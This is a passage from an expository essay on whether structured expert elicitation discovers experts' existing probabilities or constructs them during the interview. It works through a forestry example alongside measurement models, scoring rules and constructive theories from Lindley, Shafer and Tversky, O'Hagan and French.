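# Does structured expert elicitation discover probabilities or build them?

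## What it means to discover or to build a probability

Structured expert elicitation is a family of procedures for getting probabilities from people who know a subject well when data are missing or too thin to settle a question. Engineers have used it for nuclear installations, and health economists use it to judge new treatments. *Uncertain Judgements* (O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues, 2006) works through the case of a timber company that is considering planting a species it has never grown and consults a forestry expert. Suppose the company asks her for the chance that the average yield on its land will exceed 45 cubic metres of timber per tree. She has known the species for twenty years but has never put a number on anything like this. After some thought, she answers 30%.

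On one reading, she already believed to a degree of 30% that the yield would pass that mark, and the question revealed that belief. On the other reading, she knew a great deal about soils, frost and other plantations, but had no definite degree of belief in this claim until the question made her form one. The difference matters to the company. If she already held the 30% belief, a competent interviewer asking different questions should also get 30%. If the interview produced it, another interview might have produced 15% or 45%, and the company would then have to ask which interview produces better probabilities.

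Practitioners describe elicitation both as discovering probabilities and as building them. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) define it as extracting expert knowledge and formulating it as probability distributions in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a report for healthcare decision-makers. The statistician Oakley uses both descriptions in one paragraph of his web page *Expert elicitation*, where he says that the process extracts an expert's beliefs and that the analyst has to find a way of constructing a full distribution from a few simple judgements. O'Hagan and colleagues, Oakley among them, write more bluntly that probabilities are "not pre-formed numbers just waiting to be expressed". They say that people form probabilities in response to questions, and that the context is likely to affect the result a good deal.

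### The vocabulary

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Statisticians usually call it a personal or subjective probability to distinguish it from a frequency, which is the share of times an event happens over a long run of repetitions. Elicitation deals with credences because most of its questions are about events that happen only once. O'Hagan and colleagues argue that even if 25% of all sites planted with the species yield more than 45 cubic metres a tree, it doesn't follow that the company's site has a 25% chance of doing so. Nobody drew that site at random, the expert knows its latitude, altitude and geology, and no other site is quite like it.

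An elicitation is a procedure for getting a person to state probabilities, and the facilitator is the person who runs it. The number that comes out is the elicited probability, whether or not anyone held it beforehand. The credence that the expert held before the procedure began, if she had one, is her prior credence. (Bayesian statisticians use "prior" for a distribution that they will go on to update with data. A prior in their sense may itself be the output of an elicitation.)

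Facilitators often ask about a quantity instead of an event, and then they want quantiles. A quantile is a value below which a stated share of the probability lies. The forester might say the yield is as likely to be above 40 cubic metres as below, which makes 40 her median, or 50% quantile. She might add quartiles of 34 and 46, which put a quarter of the probability below 34 and a quarter above 46.

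Her answers now constrain one another. Stated probabilities are coherent if they follow the rules of probability. Someone who gives a 25% chance to yields above 46 cannot coherently give 20% to yields above 45, since every yield above 46 is also above 45. The forester's 30% for yields above 45 meets this requirement. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out to be true, so about 30% of the claims to which a person gives 30% should be true. Checking whether the forester is well calibrated would take many judgements, not just those about one plantation. O'Hagan (2019) reports in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that in studies where people gave intervals they were 95% sure of, perhaps as few as 65% of the intervals contained the true value. He adds that researchers may unconsciously pick quantities with surprising values, which would make some of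 the apparent overconfidence an artefact of the questions.

### Three protocols

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) single out three established protocols, which together have been used in more than a hundred commissioned applications. They know of no well-powered experiment that compares the protocols.

In the Sheffield method (SHELF), experts write down their judgements privately, discuss them, and then agree on a single distribution. This distribution should represent what an imagined rational impartial observer might reasonably believe after seeing their judgements and hearing the discussion.

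The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also begins with private estimates and a discussion, but each expert then gives a second private estimate. A formula, such as a plain average, combines the second estimates.

In Cooke's classical model, each expert separately answers the questions of interest, along with seed questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The experts' scores on the seed questions determine their performance weights, which set how much each expert's answers count in the combined distribution.

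The Sheffield method forms one group distribution by discussion, which is called behavioural aggregation. The IDEA protocol and the classical model use a formula instead, which is called mathematical aggregation.

### Four products under one name

People use "elicited probability" for at least four different things, and a single workshop can turn out all of them in a day.

One is a credence the expert held before the interview. If the forester had written "about 30%" in a memo last year and still believed it, the interview would only retrieve it.

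She might instead arrive with one credence and leave with another. Somebody shows her yields from a plantation she had not heard of, or she recalls a late frost at a similar altitude and thinks through what it would do to this site. The new number is her own revised credence, and it may well be better than the old one, but the elicitation helped produce it. Much of the structure in structured elicitation exists for this purpose. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) lists helping experts consider all relevant knowledge systematically as an aim of protocols. Hanea and colleagues recommend asking for upper and lower bounds even on the probability of a one-off event, where the bounds have no clear meaning within ordinary probability theory. They suggest that giving bounds prompts counterfactual thinking and so improves the best estimate, though they call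 this a sensible but insufficiently tested intuition. If it is correct, the gain comes from reasoning the expert does during the interview rather than from recall.

An analyst may also fit a distribution through a few stated points. The forester gave 34, 40 and 46. A normal curve through these points gives about a 1.2% chance of a yield above 60 cubic metres. A Student-t curve with three degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails, passes through the same points and gives about 4.2%. She said nothing to favour either figure. Hanea notes, in an account of the classical model, that a parametric curve adds information to the three percentiles experts usually give, and that this information may or may not match their views. Experts can inspect a curve and object to it, but they may also accept one with an odd feature. In 2014, O'Hagan facilitated a workshop for health planning in England on long-term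 illness among people over 85. The final curve gave zero probability to a fall of more than 2% in the rate of such conditions. The experts accepted this as close enough, but the zero was not anyone's credence, and O'Hagan concedes that so hard a limit might be unrealistic.

The last product is a group distribution. If three foresters say 10%, 30% and 80%, their average is 40%, which none of them believes. O'Hagan asks, "Whose probability distribution is this?" He says the result of a formula is clearly not any individual's belief. Discussion is not obviously better, since a group may reach its answer by compromise, and it is far from clear that a group has beliefs of its own. The Sheffield method addresses this difficulty by attributing the distribution to an imagined observer, but that observer is fictional and can have held no credence before the workshop began.

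### Knowledge without a number

A middle view between discovery and construction is that the expert's knowledge exists before the elicitation but the number does not. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) states this view clearly. It describes elicitation as starting from "yet unquantified expert knowledge", which somebody has to convert into probability distributions because experts do not tend to think in them. Similarly, a person who has walked to work for years knows the way well but may never have had a belief about its length in metres. If asked, she works out a new answer, though her knowledge of the walk tightly constrains it.

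O'Hagan and colleagues describe how such a conversion might go for a medical expert. She is asked whether a new asthma drug will raise a measure of lung function by at least 100 millilitres, and she may know that six out of seven existing drugs are claimed to do so. Because the new drug is different, she adjusts six-sevenths for how representative the others seem. To help her fix the scale, the facilitator may tell her to say one-sixth if she believes the new drug will do this as strongly as she believes the next throw of a die will be a six. She may first encounter both the comparison and the scale during the interview.

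The more tightly the expert's knowledge constrains the number, the closer the middle view comes to discovery. If every sensible way of converting the forester's knowledge gave between 28% and 32%, calling 30% "her probability" would be a harmless shorthand. If sensible conversions ranged from 10% to 60%, the number would depend mostly on the choice of procedure. How widely they range is an empirical question, and the answer could easily differ between a forester asked about trees and somebody asked about an unprecedented event.

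### Four tests of discovery

If elicitation discovers credences, four things should hold:

1. The credence existed before anyone asked the question.
2. Equivalent procedures give the same number.
3. The number stays put when the expert learns nothing new.
4. Any change during the procedure comes from clearing up a misunderstanding, and not from new evidence or inference.

Prior existence is the most direct of these and the hardest to check. A memo, a bet or an earlier forecast would be evidence that an expert already held the probability, but most experts leave no such record. Asking them in advance doesn't solve the problem, because that is also an elicitation.

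Equivalence is easier to study. O'Hagan ran a small experiment over ten training courses, with about 90 participants on each of two versions. Everyone judged the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. The order was random, and participants didn't see the second question until they had answered the first. Those who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both, and the pattern held in every course, with a single inversion in one. This is anchoring, the influence of a number already in mind. In another exercise, on China's medal total at the next summer Olympics, participants gave an average probability of 0.077 to "less than 60". When the form split that range into two categories, the two together received 0.104. O'Hagan cautions that the medal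 sample was small and proves little. The participants were also taking a course on elicitation and had no special knowledge of the census or Olympic sport, so the results are better evidence about credences that people make up on the spot than about those of a forester with twenty years' experience.

Stable answers over time do not by themselves show that an expert held the probability before the first interview. An expert who gives 30% on Monday and 30% on Friday may simply remember Monday's answer, and could remember it just as well if Monday's interview had created it.

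PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns in its guidance that people sometimes give the mean when asked for the median, which is wrong when the distribution is skewed. A forester who says 43, hears what a median is and changes her answer to 40 has corrected her report, perhaps without changing her belief. Other changes are harder to classify. In the Sheffield method, the facilitator asks each expert to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside her plausible range, and to widen the range if she would not think the news was probably mistaken. If she widens it, nobody can tell without a record of her reasons whether she misunderstood "plausible" the first time or has just thought of a new way for the yield to be low.

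An expert's answers can fail a test even if the expert has a definite credence to discover, just as a person has a definite weight even if their bathroom scales read differently on carpet and on tile. Anchoring, for example, might pull the answer away from the credence. The standard account of the medal result presupposes a credence, since it treats people's answers as a compromise between what they actually believe and an even spread of probability over the categories. A shift between formats could therefore mean either that the format distorts a real credence or that there is no credence at all. If the gap shrank and the answers settled on one value as facilitators removed known sources of distortion, that would favour a real credence, although it could also mean that the improved procedures had come to share a bias. Passing a test is also inconclusive, because an expert with stable knowledge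 and a fixed method of converting it into a probability could construct the same new number every time.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely an elicited probability matches the expert's prior credence. Accuracy is how closely it matches events, and calibration is only one part of accuracy. A forester who says 30% about every site, in a region where 30% of sites do well, is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in choosing between them. An elicited probability can be faithful but inaccurate, or accurate but unfaithful. For example, an elicitation might produce the same probability for 100 claims, each about a different site, which the company could check once the trees have grown.

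| | Well calibrated | Badly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to a prior credence | She believed each claim at 70% and says so; 70 come true | She believed each claim at 90% and says so; 60 come true |
| No prior credence to match | She had no number; the procedure produces 70%; 70 come true | She had no number; the procedure produces 90%; 60 come true |

The forester at the top right reported her beliefs exactly, but they were wrong. The one at the bottom left gave the company excellent numbers that she did not hold before the elicitation. Which result is better depends on the client's purpose. A timber company should prefer the second because it wants to know about trees, while a historian of forestry who wants to know what experts believed should prefer the first. The facilitator should therefore leave the 90% alone if she wants to record the forester's belief, and challenge it if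 she wants to improve the forecast.

The literature sometimes conflates accuracy with fidelity. Soares and colleagues ask that elicitation assure "accurate probabilistic judgments", but they explain this as describing the expert's "inherently unobservable beliefs", which is fidelity. Because beliefs can't be observed, fidelity is harder to test than accuracy. The company can measure its trees and compare them with the forecast, but nobody can check what the forester believed before the interview, so claims about fidelity have to rest on indirect signs, such as an old memo, a second interview, or a change of answer and the reason she gave for it.

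## Theories of what an elicited probability measures

Any claim that the forester's answer matches a belief she already held depends on a theory of how the two are related. On some theories, she already had a definite credence and her answer measures it. On others, the answer is a judgement she works out during the interview from knowledge that had no number attached. Both kinds of theory can support the same questions and even the same arithmetic, but they differ on what an expert is doing when she corrects an inconsistency.

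### A true credence behind the answer

*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) gives the most explicit measurement theory. It compares assessing probabilities to surveying land. A surveyor's angles and distances rarely fit the laws of plane geometry exactly, because every reading contains some error, so the surveyor adjusts them until they fit. Stated probabilities likewise rarely fit the laws of probability exactly. One of the three authors assessed how another would eventually die, and gave probabilities of 0.33 to heart failure, 0.27 to cancer, 0.23 to other diseases and 0.12 to unnatural causes. These add up to 0.95 instead of 1.

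Lindley and colleagues' model distinguishes the event, the expert's underlying coherent probability for it, and the probability she states. An investigator, who may be somebody else or the expert in a more careful mood, has to judge how well the coherent probability tracks the world and how closely the stated probability follows the coherent one. The first judgement concerns accuracy, and the second is close to what fidelity means here, provided the expert held the coherent probability beforehand. The model also assumes that the stated probability gives information about the event only through the coherent probability, so somebody who knew that the forester's coherent probability was 0.35 would learn nothing more about the trees from hearing her say 0.40.

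In the internal approach, the investigator can then use the answers to estimate the expert's coherent probabilities. In the external approach, the investigator treats the answers as data and revises his or her own probability for the event.

Suppose the timber company also worries about needle blight, a fungal disease. Let A be the event that the neighbouring estate plants the same species, and B a serious outbreak on the company's site within ten years. The forester answers four questions:

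- P(A) = 0.30
- P(B given A) = 0.50
- P(B given not-A) = 0.20
- P(B) = 0.40

Her first three answers imply that the fourth should be 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.29, but she said 0.40.

On the internal approach, she has estimated one number twice, directly and by way of the neighbour. If her four answers contain independent errors, each with variance 1, the direct estimate has variance 1. The indirect estimate has a variance of about 0.30² + 0.70² + (0.50 − 0.20)², or 0.67, because an error in any of its three ingredients moves the total by only a fraction of that error's size. Lindley and colleagues weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which gives (0.67 × 0.40 + 0.29) ÷ 1.67, or about 0.334. The other answers also move, to roughly 0.32 for A, 0.52 for B given A and 0.25 for B given not-A, and the four now agree apart from rounding.

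The formula also gives the new figure about two and a half times the precision of her direct answer (precision is the inverse of the variance). That gain depends heavily on the errors being independent. In an example about an energy crisis in the United States, bringing in a second event triples the precision when the errors are independent. When the errors have correlations of 0.5, it raises the precision by only 50%, although the reconciled probability stays at 0.67. The authors expect positive correlations in most applications, since a person thinks about many of the same factors each time.

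The external approach can give a quite different probability. Say the company gave an outbreak a probability of 0.25 before it hired the forester. According to its records, she gives answers like these three times as often about sites that later have an outbreak as about sites that don't. This triples the odds of an outbreak from 1:3 to 1:1, so the company should now say 0.50. That is higher than both the 0.40 she stated and the 0.29 her other answers imply, because it is the company's own probability and not an estimate of her belief. In a published illustration, a person gives 0.6 to an event and 0.3 to its failing to happen. The internal approach yields 0.65 and the external approach 0.77, given an investigator who started at 0.5 and thinks fairly well of the person's judgement. In an extreme case, a weather forecaster always says 0.6 before rain and 0.4 before a dry day, so anyone who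 knows this can be certain of rain on hearing 0.6.

For a client who wants a good forecast, the external approach requires only a stable relation between what the expert says and what happens, whether or not the expert has a hidden credence. Only the internal approach involves a claim to have discovered something about the expert.

### Estimating a belief or making one

The 0.334 can be read as an estimate of something the forester already believed. Lindley and colleagues assume that a person has coherent probabilities "in some sense" and that elicitation distorts them, though they put "true" in quotation marks when they call these probabilities true.

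But the same calculation also makes sense if the forester held no probability of 0.334 before the elicitation. When the facilitator shows her that her answers conflict, she has to decide what to think now, and she may adopt the compromise the formula offers. The weights then describe how ready she is to give up each answer, rather than how noisily she reports each belief. In 1954 the statistician Savage, whom Lindley and colleagues quote at length, complained that the theory of personal probability tells people to remove an inconsistency without telling them which opinion to change. He observed that people give up opinions they feel unsure of to keep those they feel sure of, but he knew of no way to make "sure" and "unsure" precise.

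She may also reject the compromise. Perhaps the conflict makes her think of spores blowing in from plantations further away, so she raises P(B given not-A) from 0.20 to about 0.36 and keeps her 0.40. Someone who believes in the hidden credence can say that the 0.20 misreported a belief that already took the spores into account. It is at least as natural to say that she had forgotten about the spores and has now changed her mind, and both explanations fit all the numbers.

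If an elicited probability were a true value plus random error, repeated elicitations would scatter around that value and their average would approach it, as with a surveyor's measurements. Lindley and colleagues concede that beliefs generally can't be measured repeatedly in this way, because people remember what they thought and said last time. The assumptions about error are therefore very hard to check, even though the corrected probabilities depend on them. One subject, asked about the cause of his own death, gave five categories probabilities that added up to 0.83. If every answer has the same error variance, each category should gain 0.034. If the variance is constant on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability), one category gains 0.06 and two gain only 0.01. At most one of these corrections can be right if the aim is to recover true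 probabilities, but both can serve as suggestions if the aim is to help the subject settle on a coherent set.

An obvious objection to the model is that it allows the expert to be incoherent but requires the investigator to be coherent. The paper replies that an incoherent investigator's judgements would also need reconciling, as might those of whoever reconciled them, so coherence has to enter somewhere. It considers it reasonable to suppose that a fallible person can find and repair inconsistencies on further reflection, perhaps with paper and pencil. This seems right, but it doesn't much support the view that elicitation discovers probabilities, because people also form new opinions during that kind of reflection.

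Lindley and colleagues accept that it will often be enough for the facilitator to tell the forester to reconcile her own numbers. They still defend the explicit model because it shows what information a reconciliation needs, such as which answers are firm and which errors are correlated. They admit that nobody had yet shown that experts or laypeople could supply this information for a non-trivial problem.

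The measurement theory could survive in a weaker form, in which the "true" probability is the one the forester would settle on after ideal reflection, even if it had never crossed her mind. She could have that disposition before the interview, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. This requires all good courses of reflection to lead her to the same probability. If she would reach 0.30 by thinking about the neighbour first and 0.40 by thinking about spores first, and more reflection wouldn't close the gap, the investigator has no single probability to estimate.

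### From a few answers to a whole curve

For elicitation to discover a belief about a continuous quantity, such as timber yield, the expert must already hold a full probability distribution rather than a single probability. The forester gave only three numbers, her median and quartiles, which don't determine the density at every possible yield. Analysts usually choose a standard family of curves and fit it to the answers. Oakley and O'Hagan, in *Uncertainty in Prior Elicitations* (2007), object that this forces the expert's beliefs into the chosen family and ignores the other curves that fit her answers equally well.

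They treat the expert's density as an unknown function that the analyst must infer. The analyst begins with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves under which the heights at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. Its average is some ordinary curve, such as a normal density whose centre and spread are uncertain. Heights at neighbouring points tend to be similar, so smooth curves are more likely than jagged ones. The analyst then treats each of the expert's judgements as an observation. When the forester says that a quarter of the probability lies below 34 cubic metres, she fixes the area under her curve to the left of 34. An area is a sum of heights, so the analyst can update the distribution over curves with standard formulas, and then discard any curve that goes below zero. The result is an average curve with a band of uncertainty around it.

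Applying this to her quartiles of 34 and 46 would show fairly directly how little she has said about extreme yields. Where a normal curve and a fat-tailed one give different probabilities for yields above 60, the Gaussian process includes that difference in its uncertainty instead of selecting one curve. The company could then see whether the difference affects its decision to plant. The facilitator needn't ask more if planting makes sense on both curves, but if it makes sense on only one, the next question should be about yields above 60.

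The band describes the analyst's uncertainty about what the forester thinks. This assumes that she has a definite opinion about every part of the range, which she may not. Oakley and O'Hagan allow for imprecise answers by treating a stated probability as the expert's probability plus an error, and they concede that usually more than one density can correctly represent a person's knowledge. Part of the band's width comes from questions the analyst has not asked, and asking them would narrow it. Another part may come from the forester having no opinion about some of the range, in which case a further question would make her form one. The curves look the same in either case, so it is hard to tell the analyst's uncertainty about her opinion from her lack of one.

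The same difficulty affects how statisticians judge elicitation. In a review of elicitation methods, Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan (2005) call an elicitation successful if it faithfully represents the person's opinion, whether or not that opinion is true. They attribute the shortage of data on how well the methods work to the lack of a clear way to learn what a person believes without using an elicitation method.

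### What scoring rules secure

Another way to pursue fidelity is to make honesty pay. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a reward or a penalty, and it is proper if people expect to do best by stating their actual credence. The quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, charges (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, where q is the stated probability. Someone whose credence is p expects to pay

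p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forester's answer q does not affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when she states p. If she believes the probability is 0.30, she therefore expects a penalty of 0.21 for stating 0.30 and 0.22 for stating 0.20 or 0.40. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between her answer and the outcome (1 for an outbreak, 0 for none), her expected penalty would be 0.3 + 0.4q, which is lowest when she answers zero.

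The proof needs several assumptions. She has to care only about the expected penalty. If she is averse to risk, she can reduce her risk under the quadratic rule by reporting a probability closer to 0.5, where the penalty is the same whatever happens. She must have no larger stake elsewhere, such as a contract to manage the plantation if the company decides to plant. The outcome has to become known, and she has to expect that it will. Even then, the incentive to report honestly is weak close to her actual credence, since misstating it by 0.05 raises her expected penalty by only 0.0025.

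More basically, the proof assumes that she already has a single credence, p. Suppose instead that she regards anything from 0.20 to 0.40 as reasonable. Whichever value in that range she took as her credence, reporting it would minimise her expected penalty. If she wants to make the worst expected penalty as small as possible, she should say 0.40. If she prefers to minimise the most she could lose by picking the wrong value, she should say 0.30. The scoring rule is proper in both cases, but her answer depends on how she handles her indecision.

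A proper scoring rule also gives her an incentive to report the credence she has when she answers, which may differ from the one she brought to the interview. If the prospect of a bonus leads her to spend an afternoon studying old disease maps, and her credence moves from 0.30 to 0.45, she should report 0.45. The rule has then worked as intended, but the elicited probability no longer matches her earlier credence. Defenders of scoring rules can say that the rule is meant to stop people from misreporting whatever they end up thinking, and that a score still measures a number's accuracy no matter how the number arose. Both points are correct, but neither supports the claim that elicitation finds credences already in place.

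### Probabilities worked out from knowledge

In *The Assessment of Prior Distributions in Bayesian Analysis* (1967), Winkler denied that an assessor has a built-in prior distribution for the statistician to collect. Questioning helps the assessor turn knowledge into a distribution, and a different method of questioning may lead the assessor to view the problem differently and reach another distribution.

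Suppose we ask the forester what share of seedlings will survive their first winter. Asked for her quartiles, she says 0.45 and 0.75. Asked how large a sample her experience is worth, she says it is like having watched 20 seedlings, of which 12 survived. A standard Bayesian conversion of that second answer gives quartiles of roughly 0.53 and 0.68, a much narrower distribution. Neither answer has to be a mistake, since she may have thought about bad winters when she gave the quartiles and ordinary ones when she pictured the seedlings. In such a case, Winkler aimed for a "satisficing" prior, one good enough to use. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's term for making a choice that meets a standard without being the best possible.

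Whether a distribution is "good enough" depends on what the company will use it for. The forester and the facilitator can compare the two distributions, work out why they differ, and stop when every distribution she would still accept leads to the same decision. This is a stricter standard than stopping because she is tired of answering questions.

Tversky, a co-author of the measurement model, helped write a fuller constructive account seven years later. Shafer and Tversky (1985), in *Languages and Designs for Probability Judgment*, describe the weighing of evidence as a mental experiment whose design affects the result. Their first example is an estimate of a quantity rather than a probability, the number of eggs the United States produces in a day. One could guess the number of chickens and how many eggs each one lays. Most people would do better with a design that has them guess the number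 of people and how many eggs each one eats, allowing for waste and exports, because they know more about people eating eggs than about hens.

In Shafer and Tversky's account, a person judges a probability by comparing the evidence with a game of chance. To say that an event has a probability of 0.30 is to judge that the evidence supports it about as strongly as knowing that a chance device produced it 30% of the time would. Shafer and Tversky don't claim that such a device exists, or that the evidence resembles it in other respects. They say a person can make the comparison vivid by asking how often such things happen in similar cases, how strongly the causes at work tend to produce the event, or at what odds she would bet on it. They stress that no particular frequency, causal tendency or betting rate has to exist before the person deliberates.

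Shafer and Tversky prefer questions about frequencies and causes to questions about bets. A person can always ask herself how she would bet, whatever her evidence, but the question doesn't direct her to that evidence. People also generally bet on a team because they think it will win, and seldom work out what they think by looking at their bets. Some writers argue that the prospect of losing money makes people think more carefully, but Shafer and Tversky found very little empirical evidence for this.

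One of their cases is a 1,650-yard swimming race. Curt Langley has swum the first 1,000 yards in 9 minutes 25 seconds, about half a minute faster than his previous best pace, and his only close rival, Cowan, is some 12 yards behind. A spectator could guess Curt's chance of winning directly. Or she could estimate how likely he is to keep up the pace, slow down or collapse, and his chance of winning in each case. Suppose she gives these three possibilities probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and puts Curt's chances of winning in them at 0.95, 0.50 and 0.50. His overall chance of winning is then 0.86.

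This is the same arithmetic that produced 0.29 for the forester. For Lindley and colleagues, the longer calculation gives another estimate of a probability the person already has. For Shafer and Tversky, it gives a better argument, because the spectator knows a lot about Curt's steadiness and very little directly about whether he will win. The argument's conclusion is 0.86, which others can criticise by challenging the premises. The last 0.50 is a weak premise, since Shafer and Tversky say there is no telling what would happen if Curt collapses, but it hardly affects the result because the probability of a collapse is only 5%.

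Another of their cases is harder to fit to any theory of discovery. Fossil hunters in Kenya found three forms of early human relative from the same period and wanted to know how many species they represented. Two of the forms had never been found in Java or China, where the third was common. Shafer and Tversky suggest that an analyst first set probabilities that ignore this absence, and then update on it. In this design, the analyst constructs even the prior for the purpose, using only part of the evidence. Those prior probabilities are not the analyst's present credences, because the analyst already knows about Java and China, and they need never have been anyone's.

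Shafer and Tversky treat theories of probability as languages, each with its own scale and rules of combination. In the usual Bayesian language, the probabilities of a blight outbreak and of no outbreak must add up to 1. In the language of belief functions, which Shafer developed, a person compares evidence to a message whose meaning depends on known chances. If a colleague who is reliable 80% of the time tells a forester that blight is coming, she can assign 0.8 to an outbreak and 0 to no outbreak, and leave 0.2 uncommitted, because an unreliable message is evidence for neither. Shafer and Tversky think that the better language may depend on the problem and the user's skill, and that a judgement made in one may have no direct translation into the other.

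One worry is that with so many designs and languages available, an expert could arrive at any number she liked. They reply that designs differ in quality, as the egg example shows, and that the result is open to counter-arguments. But they offer no formal criteria for choosing a design and leave the choice to the user's ingenuity. They also liken weighing evidence to weighing an object on a pan balance, and an object has its weight before anybody puts it on the pan. This may show that evidence has some strength before the comparison, but it doesn't follow that the forester had already made the comparison or had a credence corresponding to the result.

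### Forming the belief first

In *Belief Assessment* (1995), Curley and co-authors argue that a person constructs a probability in two steps, first forming a belief and then assessing a probability that qualifies it. Forming the belief takes reasoning as well as judgement, while assessing the probability takes only judgement. They think research on subjective probability had concentrated on judgement and so had left methods for forming beliefs underdeveloped.

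The forester might first reason that an outbreak is a real danger because blight needs damp springs and the site lies in a valley, and only then consider how sure she is. An interviewer who immediately asks for a number between 0 and 1 helps her with the second step but not the first. Curley and co-authors acknowledged that the procedures analysts already used helped experts communicate their beliefs, but they expected large improvements from better support for the reasoning itself.

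On this view, part of the interview is discovery and part is construction. The forester may have believed for years that valley sites are prone to blight, and a facilitator who draws this out has discovered something, but the 0.40 may still be new. The facilitator may also change the belief itself, for instance by asking what would make an outbreak unlikely. Recording the reasons separately from the probability would at least sometimes show which had happened. Suppes (2007), in *Where do Bayesian priors come from?*, complains that the literature on foundations almost entirely lacks detailed discussion of how differences in past experience shape the priors people form. A constructive theory needs such an account more than a measurement theory does, because it can't take the credence as given.

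### Archaeology and architecture

Research on preferences went through a similar dispute, with more evidence on the constructive side. Slovic (1995) reports in *The construction of preference* that two decades of work had led to the view that people often construct preferences during elicitation. Much of the evidence came from preference reversals. In a typical case, people choose a gamble with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. Choosing and pricing should rank the gambles the same way if both reveal one underlying preference. Slovic asks how one can define preferences, and in what sense they exist, if different procedures rank the options differently.

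Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare the two views to archaeology, which uncovers values that are already there, and architecture, which builds them. They think measuring preferences is often architecture, and conclude that it needs a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding faults in the construction.

Part of this carries over to probability. Credences can fail the equivalence test, as preferences do in preference reversals. The idea of a building code also applies, since structured protocols are already something like one, with rules about the order of questions, private answers and feedback.

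But whether a factual judgement is correct depends on something outside the person making it. If a diner wavers between soup and salad and a procedure tips her towards soup, there may be no fact that makes her wrong. If a procedure tips the forester towards 0.10 for blight on a damp site, and most similar plantations have had blight, it has led her into a mistake. She can discover this by looking at the evidence again, and the company can discover it by comparing her probabilities with outcomes over many sites. So even if the interview built this probability, it doesn't follow that the probability is arbitrary, as it might for a preference for soup.

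The strength of this reply depends on how much evidence there is. If records exist for hundreds of similar plantations, the way experts construct a probability should have little effect on the result. For an unprecedented disease, two careful experts could construct probabilities of 0.05 and 0.40 from the same thin evidence without either making an obvious error. This case is much closer to the one Slovic describes, except that the disease will eventually either arrive or not.

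Payne and colleagues also say that the building code must depend on the purpose of the valuation, such as design or prediction. Purpose matters similarly when eliciting credences, since the historian of forestry and the timber company need different interviews.

### Probabilities for an imagined reasoner

In the abstract of *Whose Judgement?* (2024), Simon French, a Bayesian statistician and decision analyst, writes that eliciting preferences in many cases constructs them, by applying a person's broader values to the issue at hand. He says only that subjective probabilities "need eliciting". There he is mainly concerned with whose uncertainties the analyst should elicit, and he argues that the answer may differ between statistical, risk and decision analysis. He also allows for a model that combines several people's judgements. The journal published the article with a comment by Phillips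 (2024) and a reply from French.

French goes further in *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction* (2025), a paper for the Royal Statistical Society's 2026 conference. He takes from Shafer the idea that an analysis guides people by analogy. The statistician imagines a "model scientist" in a simplified world, gives it a prior distribution, and works out what it should conclude from the data. The real scientists watch and draw their own conclusions. French compares this to how a religious parable informs moral thinking.

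The model scientist's prior might record what the lead scientist believes, but French says this is not very common, since a team hoping for an exciting result could let its hopes outweigh the data. It might instead summarise the published literature, favour simple explanations, or approximate complete ignorance. The statistician may choose its shape partly to make the computation run smoothly. French accepts that the finished prior may not represent what any of the scientists knows, and that it may be an amalgam of "several real and imaginary perspectives". It does not belong to any one person whose credence before the elicitation could be used to check it. The Sheffield method's rational impartial observer is a similar device.

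French argues that the real scientists remain responsible for the inference, in reply to the objection that nobody has a reason to care what an imaginary scientist concludes. They vary the assumptions, see which conclusions still hold, and judge whether the analysis is good enough for their purpose, or "requisite". This is close to Winkler's satisficing, applied to the whole analysis instead of the prior alone, and it has the same weakness, that much depends on who decides what is good enough. French wants the statistician to challenge the scientists throughout because the statistician has less at stake in the result.

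French also thinks that probability can't express every uncertainty in an analysis. He quotes Lindley's 1992 claim that uncertainty about any unknown quantity should be described by numbers that obey the probability calculus, and argues against it, though he says he would dearly like it to be true. His counterexample is the judgement that a model is good enough. An analyst could give a probability that this judgement is wrong, but would then have to judge whether that probability was any good, and so on without end. Lindley and colleagues stopped much the same regress in 1978 by assuming a coherent investigator, whereas French leaves the judgement unquantified and asks scientists to report it in words.

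French distinguishes "soft" elicitation, which helps people work out what the problem is and what causes might be at work, from "hard" elicitation, which obtains quantities for a model, and he sees a gradual passage from one to the other. He thinks sound quantitative models are possible where people understand cause and effect fairly well and lack only measurements, but that good models can't exist yet where people barely understand it. A forester who knows how blight spreads, but not how damp a particular valley gets, lacks only measurements. If she were asked about a disease that nobody had ever seen, she could still answer "0.40", but on French's view the facilitator should find out whether she has any model of the disease before asking for a number.

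## The Sheffield method: what the experts are asked to judge

In a Sheffield workshop, much of the day can pass before anyone asks the experts about the quantity the client cares about. O'Hagan ran a 2014 workshop on long-term illness among people over 85, which he describes in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. The group spent the morning on training, a practice question and a review of the evidence, and started on the client's question at 14:15. Any credences the experts arrived with could have changed by then.

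O'Hagan developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) with Oakley. His web page on the method, *SHELF*, dates the first release of its templates and software to 2008. The most detailed instructions are in *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). O'Hagan and Oakley both sat on EFSA's working group, so the guidance is good evidence of what the method's designers want. In one invented case from the guidance, four experts judge how contaminated a food will be on delivery if it had 100 bacteria per gram at the EU border.

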